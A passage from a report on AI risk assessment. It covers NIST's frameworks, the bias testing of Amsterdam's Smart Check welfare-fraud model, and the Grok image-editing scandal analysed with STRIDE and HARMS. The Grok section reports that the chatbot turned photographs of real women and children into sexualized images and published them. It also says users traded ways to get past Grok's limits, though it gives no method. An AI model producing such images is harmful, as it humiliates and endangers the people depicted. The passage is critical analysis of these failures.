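Even the exact figures don't prove that the minority's risk is higher. If its true risk were 10%, a group of 40 would still have eight or more serious cases about 4% of the time. The hospital does have a good reason to look into the difference.

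NIST's framework would help the hospital notice the conflict. It includes separate outcomes for evaluating privacy and fairness, and NIST suggests breaking down accuracy results by segment of the data. However, NIST says that measuring a trade-off doesn't settle how to resolve it. That depends on the values involved, and the organization should decide transparently and be able to justify its decision. NIST doesn't give a value for ε or a maximum error for a small group, and it doesn't rank privacy against fairness. Two hospitals could set ε to 0.1 and 1 respectively, and both could say they had followed the framework.

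NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This suggests that a system's excellent privacy can't make up for scores that put a minority in danger. The principle is less helpful for choosing between two options that both leave a serious weakness.

The hospital may be able to avoid the choice. One of the outcomes under Manage is to consider alternatives that don't use AI, and nurses could check minority patients more often while the hospital investigates. Or a few trusted analysts could use the exact figures to correct the model inside the hospital, without sending the figures to the vendor. The patients' privacy would then depend on access controls, so the security team would have to take part in a decision that began as a conflict between privacy and fairness.

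### NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI

NIST does its main work on AI security in a separate program. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI to defend against cyberattacks, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

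The hospital's stolen training data would fall under both the AI Risk Management Framework and the profile. The profile also covers criminals who use AI to write convincing e-mails to hospital staff, a threat the hospital would face even if it had no AI of its own. The model's poor scores for rural patients and the nurse's confusion over the number 70 fall outside the profile's three areas, unless an attacker caused them.

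NIST divides its own work similarly. The AI program of its Information Technology Laboratory leads the AI Risk Management Framework. The profile comes from the Applied Cybersecurity Division, which focuses mainly on how AI affects cybersecurity and privacy risks, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*. In a company, the security team would normally use the profile and the responsible-AI team the framework. NIST doesn't require this, and it also intends the framework for many other people, including designers, lawyers and the staff who buy AI systems.

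NIST warns against managing AI risks in isolation, and it refers readers of the AI framework to the Cybersecurity Framework for security guidance. It held three online sessions on the profile in April and May 2026 for leaders in both cybersecurity and AI. In November 2026 it was still reviewing comments on the draft. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* web page now describes the draft under a new name, in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

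Some of NIST's security staff are now dealing with harms that have no adversary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. It covers attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and one proposed next step is to update NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Such an update could give security teams instructions for incidents in which nobody broke in. But NIST also continues to treat attacks separately, and in November 2026 it released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, this time focused on AI agents (NIST, 2026).

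NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes another draft, with guidance for combining cybersecurity, privacy, AI and other technology risks in a single portfolio so that executives can compare them in financial, mission and reputational terms. This could keep a fairness problem from being overlooked when it has no place in the security team's records. It could also revive the habit of counting harm to outsiders only when it hurts the organization. A hospital's mission includes its patients' health, but the mission of a company that sells facial recognition may not include the people its cameras record.

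### The dispute over revising the framework

On July 23, 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that calls for changes to the framework. According to a notice now on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

NIST has accepted the task, but in August 2026 it still described a new version as in progress. March 2026 slides by NIST (2026) list the removals among the plan's assignments. NIST will update the Playbook only after it revises the framework. In the meantime, version 1.0 remains available with the disputed wording. NIST has also started to extend the framework. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

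The removals would affect some parts of the framework much more than others. One category under Govern covers prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks, and an outcome under Map calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. None of the 72 outcomes mentions misinformation or climate change by name, although one covers the environmental impact of training and running models. A narrow revision could leave the fairness characteristic and the three categories of bias almost unchanged, while a broad one might also remove the word "equity" from NIST's description of fairness, or the environmental outcome.

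The White House's stated reasons are brief. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that the plan also requires AI systems bought by the government to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The same thinking could support the removals, because if a technical guide takes sides on disputed political questions, organizations that disagree may trust it less. Testing whether a model works equally well for different groups also doesn't require goals for the makeup of the testing team.

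The case for keeping the passages on diversity is NIST's argument, in the framework itself, that people with varied backgrounds are more likely to expose hidden assumptions and notice problems. MeriTalk reported that Nelson, a White House science official, praised NIST at the 2023 launch for an inclusive approach that "places people at the center". The Google participants who struggled to imagine other people's perspectives when they used Farsight give NIST's argument some support, but that experiment didn't test whether more diverse teams find more harms.

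The removals would therefore probably change who looks for harms more than which properties they test. But who is on the team can also affect what it tests, since a team without anyone from the hospital's minority might never think to report that group's figures separately. The framework is voluntary, so an organization that values the old wording can keep using it.

### Experts, measurement and a common vocabulary

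A more basic criticism is that risk management gives too much weight to technical experts and to whatever they can measure. The hospital can calculate the percentage of correct scores in an afternoon, but it has no comparable number for the humiliation of a patient whose pregnancy appears on a shared screen. Metcalf and colleagues raised a similar objection to algorithmic impact assessments.

Parts of the framework support this criticism. Measure has more outcomes than any other function. NIST's main audience is the people who design, build, test and operate AI systems, while affected communities belong to a separate audience that informs the main one. Under the framework, organizations should consult these communities about assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A hospital willing to accept more risk could therefore decide it needs to consult fewer patients, even though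 the patients bear the risk.

NIST warns that metrics can be too simple, that people can game them, and that they can overlook differences between groups. It asks organizations to document the risks they can't measure and to give affected people a way to report problems and appeal results. These precautions are sensible, but managers will probably give less attention to a written concern about dignity than to a falling accuracy score.

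The main argument for the framework is that it gives people in different jobs and organizations a common vocabulary. If a vendor promises a hospital a "robust" model, the vendor's security engineers might mean that the model resists attacks, while the hospital assumes that it works for rural patients. Using NIST's definition of robustness, the hospital could ask for evidence of performance in a variety of circumstances. It could also ask for separate fairness and security results, so that a good result in one couldn't hide a bad result in the other. NIST notes that developers may measure risk differently from the organizations that use their systems, and may not disclose how they measured it.

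A shared vocabulary doesn't oblige the vendor to answer, though the hospital could require the evidence in the contract. There is also little proof that the framework makes systems more trustworthy. In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, and the benefits it lists, such as better-documented decisions and stronger accountability, are what it expects users to gain.

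The change from "AI" to "SI" has made the vocabulary less consistent. NIST has renamed its general AI page *Super intelligence*, but that page's link to the AI Risk Management Framework keeps the old name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use "AI", and that AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. A hospital with an ordinary prediction model could easily assume that guidance on "super intelligence" doesn't apply to it.

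## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: assessing bias where nobody attacks

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city set out to build a fair model, but the first version was biased. The city corrected it, then found different biases when it tried the model on live applications. There was no attacker, and staff used the model as the city intended.

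Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the scandal led the government to resign in 2021.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the AI that governments use in welfare and employment. Amsterdam, however, gave its code, documents and several versions of the model to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests and officials ran them on the real data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement a first.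 MIT Technology Review's article, which also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), contains most of the interviews.

The journalists had to trust the totals that officials sent back. Lighthouse Reports says in its methodology that the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, though the results largely agree with the city's internal reports.

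### How the model chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator may request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy advisor to the city and former fraud investigator.

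The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, send fewer applicants to investigators and find real errors in a larger share of those applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

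Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It sent any application with a score above 0.56 for further investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, which can indicate someone's ethnic background.

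The model's training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so any prejudice in their choices could have affected the data. The sample was also very unlike the population the model would screen, because more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

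### The city's safeguards

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the project. It also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, although the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, describes the human checks. One enforcement employee would decide whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and someone from the income department would make the final decision. The city trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

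The register also lists a "BIO Quickscan", a brief check against the Dutch government's security baseline. A full STRIDE review would have traced the data through the system. Smart Check took address and housing details from the population register, and information on income, assets and past benefits from the city's own software. An analyst would have asked whether someone could apply under another person's name, alter an asset record or the 0.56 threshold, or read the model's scores for thousands of poor residents. The analyst would also have asked whether staff could override the model and later deny it, whether an outage could delay payments, and whether caseworkers could gain an investigator's access to bank statements.

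The analyst might also have worried about the city's openness. The journalists used the disclosed model to score an imaginary applicant, and a dishonest applicant could use it to learn which details to hide. But the city could have fixed all these weaknesses and still had a biased model.

### The recipients' advice

In the fall of 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it.

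openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, summarizes three objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control over the city's algorithms.

The developers responded to the first objection by removing age and reducing the number of variables. The second was harder to address by changing the model. At a rate of 3%, about 48 of every 1,600 applications would be fraudulent, and Smart Check would score all 1,600 people to look for them. The city could make two replies, though neither shows that scoring everyone was necessary. It could say that caseworkers already read every application, and that it was also looking for honest mistakes that could put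 people in debt, which are probably more common than fraud.

Some advocates also feared that a computer's mistakes would be harder to correct. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". A right of appeal might not have reassured recipients much. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' attitudes to AI, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic opposition.

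### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city still had to decide what fairness meant for the model. In May 2022 it published *The Fairness Handbook*, a guide for developers that includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. The tree distinguishes models that help people from models that could hurt them. For a fraud model, it recommends comparing false positives, the people the model flags without good reason.

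The city chose a measure called group-size-adjusted false positives, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share:

FP / (FP + TP + FN + TN)

FP is the number of people the model wrongly flags, TP the number it rightly flags, FN the number it wrongly lets through and TN the number it rightly lets through. The denominator is therefore the number of people in the group. The model is fair on this measure if the result is the same for every group.

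Lighthouse published enough percentages for the original model to work out all four numbers, which the table gives per 1,000 applicants. The last column is hypothetical and assumes the city reduced wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level without changing the number it rightly flagged.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch after a hypothetical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged (TP) | 209 | 354 | 354 |
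| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 137 | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly let through (FN) | 261 | 243 | 243 |
| Rightly let through (TN) | 393 | 226 | 266 |
| **City's measure:** wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 14% | 18% | 14% |
| **False positive rate:** wrongly flagged, as a share of those who shouldn't be | 26% | 44% | 34% |
| **False discovery rate:** wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% | 28% |
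| **Selection rate:** flagged, as a share of everyone | 35% | 53% | 49% |

The original model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the city's measure. But a larger share of its fraud flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, so it treated them worse by the false discovery rate. The correction makes the two groups equal on the city's measure but widens the gap in the false discovery rate.

It also disadvantages non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. They have a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants in the same position. Both groups get about 137 wrongful flags per 1,000 applicants, but the rate is higher for non-Dutch applicants because only 403 of every 1,000 were labeled as having nothing worth investigating, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants.

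Lighthouse overstates such trade-offs when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, and that this is mathematically guaranteed when the groups differ in how many people deserve investigation. A model that made no mistakes would wrongly flag nobody, and it would also narrow the gap in selection rates from 18 percentage points to about 13. The trade-off is still hard to avoid when a correction mostly moves errors from one group to another.

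The city argued that wrongful investigations hurt people, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It thought the false discovery rate put too much emphasis on how efficient the model's predictions were. Its own measure was also practical, since it can be calculated without knowing how many unflagged applicants should have been investigated. Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't show that the measure matches the legal meaning of discrimination. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) found that lawyers and data scientists were often still unsure how far such calculations overlap with the legal test.

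The measure has a more basic weakness, because it depends on the investigators' judgment. If an investigator is quicker to find fault with a foreign applicant's paperwork, a flag that should count as wrongful counts as correct, and the model looks fairer than it is. In the handbook's decision tree, developers decide whether they trust the labels before they reach any measure of error, and there are other approaches for those who don't. Given its own description of its labels, the city could easily have decided that it didn't trust them.

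### The first bias and its correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reexamined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

Leaving nationality and gender out of the model's features did not prevent bias. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

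The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organizations rarely do before they replace a human process. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. But Lighthouse found that, overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contained 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, with 45 of the first group and 60 of the second labeled as worth investigating. Counting each of the 45 as about 1.17 cases and each of the 60 as 0.875 gives both groups a total of 52.5. The remaining applicants get the opposite adjustment, so each group still adds up to 100. The model is then less likely to treat a feature as suspicious merely because it is more common among non-Western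 applicants.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same share of wrongful flags. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and people without children had widened. The city later said its bias analysis hadn't included whether applicants had children.

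Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem. A model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. The city could test more combinations, but each would contain fewer people, making the results less reliable.

### The live pilot

The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, but it started in April according to openresearch.amsterdam.

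This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. On gender and nationality, the corrected model was now biased in the same direction as the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

Smart Check also failed at its main task. It sent more applications to investigators, not fewer, and the investigators were hardly more likely to find anything worth investigating. Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 for flagging an application was too low, which makes sense because the model had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but the developers may have fitted their correction too closely to the earlier applicants.

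The city gives a more favorable account on its research site, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of performance deserves more weight because Lighthouse published its data and code, while the city's site gives no figures. But neither account supports a firm comparison with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months. MIT Technology Review, however, says a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

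The city may have been right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more women than men. Even if the model were unbiased, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, that probability would fall to about 3%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of wrongful flags. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance.

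Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't "definitely" show that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The council accepted his decision the following April. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

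### Whether an assessment can stop a project

Amsterdam's bias tests helped stop a system that the city had worked on for years. The developers knew from the start that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the first bias. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". Canada, by comparison, doesn't forbid a system for getting the highest impact score.

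The tests could stop Smart Check only for a problem they measured, though. Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had told the city to end the experiment, mainly because it thought the city shouldn't score applicants in this way at all. The city treated this advice as a list of faults to repair. It removed age from the model but continued the project, and the council stopped taking part. openresearch.amsterdam gives citizen participation much of the credit for the eventual decision to stop, which seems like too much credit because the city had overruled the same citizens before the pilot.

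De Koning doubted that any version would have satisfied the council, because there was "too much emotion in that group" and its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of discrimination by computer was one of the reasons her group had opposed the pilot. De Koning may have been right that the council would never have agreed, but if officials treat refusal as emotion, consultation can change only the details of a system, not whether it is used.

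Elected politicians had little more influence at that stage. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. She felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. In her view, questions about when profiling is justified are political and can't be settled by ticking a checkbox.

The city later abolished the Participation Council. The formal decision, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (City of Amsterdam, 2024), says an evaluation had found that the system of participation wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. The city would consult organizations that represent recipients until a new system was ready.

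Discrimination continued after the city stopped the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times.

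This argument supports testing the caseworkers much more strongly than it supports keeping Smart Check, because the pilot hadn't shown that the model was fairer or more effective than they were, and replacing them would have brought new costs and risks. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so.

In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to stop, both because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and because the city hadn't shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. The second reason could have ended the project much earlier, before anyone chose a fairness measure. To judge usefulness that early, the city would have had to compare Smart Check with other ways to prevent debt, such as simpler forms or more staff to help applicants, and decide in advance how much better the model had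 to be.

In October 2023, the City of Amsterdam (2023) wrote that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable. Its examples included parking checks and early help for people with debts. De Zwart didn't reject every use of algorithms in welfare either. He asked why the city didn't build one to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

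## Grok's image editing: misuse without a break-in

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images, which Grok posted publicly. Nobody had meant any harm in the Amsterdam case, but many of these users did, or didn't care whether they caused it. They used an editing function that Grok's maker, xAI, had given them, so they didn't have to break into anything. xAI owned X at the time, and has since become a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.

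### The images and the estimates

xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Grok has its own account on X. Users could ask it to alter a picture that someone else had posted, and the account published the result.

Interest in Grok's image editing surged on December 31, when Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

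The Times estimated how many of the images were sexual by using one AI model to find images of women and another to judge their content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, classified a random sample with AI assistance and extrapolated to all the images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period.

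| Study | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | 525,000 | January 1–7 | At least 41% were probably sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | December 29–January 8 | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | December 25–January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

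Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 41% and 65%. The Times counted only women and meant its figure to be conservative, while the Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. With a sample of 20,000, chance alone would move the 65% by less than one percentage point.

The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range rather than the minimum, and the Center's definition may include images that a court's would not.

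The Center's criteria also concern what a picture shows, not whether the person in it agreed, so Musk's picture of himself would count. The best evidence on consent is a sample of about 500 posts reported by The Guardian. Nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. The sample is too small and too different from the others to combine with them, but if even half of the Times's 1.8 million images lacked consent, Grok published 900,000 nonconsensual images in nine days.

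### What the company and the authorities did

On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable". About a week later, X barred the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. The account then didn't respond to most requests for such images, but the rule didn't cover Grok's separate app and website.

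Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok temporarily in January. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that its image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January, partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of image generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its duties and narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*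 (2026). Ofcom must let X respond to any provisional finding before making a final one.

The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, the return of any profits, and an order against further violations. It says the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and calls the weak protection "not a failure but a feature". The company replies that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. xAI had taken the same position in July, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes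 that other plaintiffs were suing xAI at the time and arguing the opposite.

### Looking for the injury with STRIDE

The main harm is that strangers can see a realistic sexual image of someone who never agreed to it. An analyst could find something related under every STRIDE heading, but none describes that harm.

| Threat | Closest match | Why it misses the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The image gives a real woman an invented body | Nobody logged in as her, and the image appeared under Grok's name |
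| Tampering | Grok altered her photograph | Her own post stayed intact, and the function exists to edit pictures |
| Repudiation | A user could deny having asked for the image | A public request shows who asked, but proof doesn't undo the image |
| Information disclosure | The image seems to reveal her body | The body is invented, and anyone could already see the original photograph |
| Denial of service | She may leave X to avoid harassment | X is still available to her, and the image hurts her even if she stays |
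| Elevation of privilege | Some users got Grok to ignore its limits | Other users had no need to |

A data-flow diagram would show the user who asks for an edit as a rectangle at the edge of the system. It would show the woman in the photograph only as data, and she might never have opened an account on X. A security analyst could confirm that the user had logged in, that nobody had altered the request on its way to Grok, and that the right picture came back.

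Elevation of privilege fits some of the later images better. Once X had barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing, a user who got one anyway had bypassed a restriction, which would count as misuse even under NIST's narrow definition. A user who got the same picture on January 2 probably hadn't bypassed any restriction, even though X said it had "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity and the picture would hurt the woman in it just as much.

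### The misuse statement and the warnings

Microsoft's misuse template, by contrast, includes a field for the person harmed. Applied to Grok before launch, it might have produced this statement: "A user could use image editing to turn someone's photograph into a sexual picture, and she could experience humiliation and fear when Grok publishes it." A second statement should cover children, who cannot consent and for whom the harm is more severe. A team could reasonably have rated both harms high for severity, scale and probability.

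Someone can write such a statement without knowing how the model works. The statement also helps identify several things the company could change: whether Grok edits pictures of real people at all, whether it makes sexual images from them, and whether it posts the results publicly.

The team could also have foreseen this misuse from earlier cases. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the same pattern of abuse to 2017, when users of a Reddit forum swapped celebrities' faces onto pornographic images. By 2019, an app called DeepNude let users digitally undress women in photographs. In September 2023, 34 such services drew more than 24 million visitors. Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X itself in January 2024, and one post had more than 47 million views before its removal. In May 2025, seven months before the surge, users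 were already getting Grok to remove women's clothes in pictures.

The kind of harm was therefore clearly foreseeable. Whether xAI could have foreseen the scale is harder to judge, because earlier tools had been much smaller. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. But xAI knew it was putting free image editing on a social network with a huge audience, and that Grok would publish the results there.

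Virginia argues that most major developers had designed their products so that people couldn't make sexualized images with them. Ding and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since journalists found that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis. That makes it harder to say how many images better safeguards would have prevented.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had produced three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle thinks X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission could disagree, but the omission shows that a harms exercise is limited by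 its scope, since a team can't write a misuse statement about a feature it has left out.

### The HARMS framework

HARMS, the checklist used to find the midnight alarms on a smart speaker, falls between the two methods. An analyst who uses it still looks for an adversary, but the adversary may be an authorized user with no technical skill.

Turk and colleagues built HARMS from research on how people use technology to abuse their partners. That research found that spying, harassment, gaslighting and restricted access were common. Like HARMS, an earlier threat model of partner abuse by Slupska and Tanczer had five kinds of threat. STRIDE covered only two of those, compromised accounts and exposed information. HARMS gives the analyst a short set of questions under each heading.

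| HARMS category | Typical question | Answer for Grok's image editing |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Which features could someone use to cause a disturbance? | Grok can publish a sexualized picture of a woman where she and her followers will see it |
| Access and infiltration | Can users gain unauthorized access or expand their control? | They don't need her account, though some try to expand what Grok will do for them |
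| Restrictions | Can one user limit what another can do? | Not directly, but she may stop posting pictures |
| Manipulation and tampering | Can someone get material for coercive control? | A user could threaten to spread a fake picture unless she pays or obeys |
| Surveillance | Can people spy on others or see their personal data? | The pictures are already public, so nobody needs to spy |

Harassment, the category missing from STRIDE, fits this case very well. Asking about manipulation also reveals the threat of blackmail, which someone looking only at what Grok publishes could miss, since a blackmailer may never post the picture.

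The categories overlap by design. In *Human HARMS*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings give the example of doxxing, in which someone gathers a person's private information through surveillance and publishes it to harass them. They recommend using HARMS together with other methods. When they compared HARMS with STRIDE on the smart speaker, they identified tampering with someone's calendar using both checklists, but found the threats to the hardware only with STRIDE.

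Turk and Talas (2026), in *Prevention of Interpersonal HARMS Through Threat Modelling*, want companies to add HARMS to the threat modeling they already do. Their example is Apple's AirTag, a tracker meant for finding lost belongings, which people soon used for stalking. Tracker companies added protections after heavy press coverage, then had to improve them after researchers found problems. Turk and Talas say a HARMS analysis done alongside STRIDE would take "minimal additional effort". That is plausible, because the analyst has already described the system, but Turk and Talas don't report a trial in a company.

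The Grok case shows gaps in HARMS. Turk and colleagues designed it for people who share access to a system, such as a couple with one speaker, and they mostly describe malicious users who harm other users. An analyst who took that literally could overlook non-users, such as a child whose picture a relative had posted. HARMS also defines harassment as causing distress through interactions, which doesn't clearly cover a sexual picture made privately that the victim never sees.

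HARMS also lacks ratings like Microsoft's for scale and frequency, so the harassment question has the same answer whether one user makes one picture or many users make a million. It assumes malice, too, although some users may have thought of the pictures as a joke.

The largest gap is probably the company's own part in the harm. Virginia says xAI marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity and instructed Grok to assume that users had good intentions. If so, some of the risk came from the product xAI wanted to sell. An analyst who asks only what a malicious user could do may take the product's purpose as given. Harms Modeling has a template for intended use, which would at least let the team question that purpose.

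### Who should own misuse

The case for giving misuse to security teams is that the people responsible don't give up. When Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to Mr. Deepfakes. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of those models to another site. Thousands of people joined a Telegram channel devoted to defeating Grok's limits. A policy written once won't stop such people. Security teams are used to opponents who look for the next weakness, and they have staff who watch for attacks and fix flaws quickly. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies failed to do this when users openly traded ways to get past Grok's limits.

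The case for responsible-AI or content-safety staff is that somebody first has to decide what the product should do. A security engineer receiving a complaint in early January could truthfully have replied that the editing function was working as designed. The paywall reduced the number of images without fixing a flaw in the software. A decision not to edit pictures of real people into sexual ones would have addressed the problem more directly.

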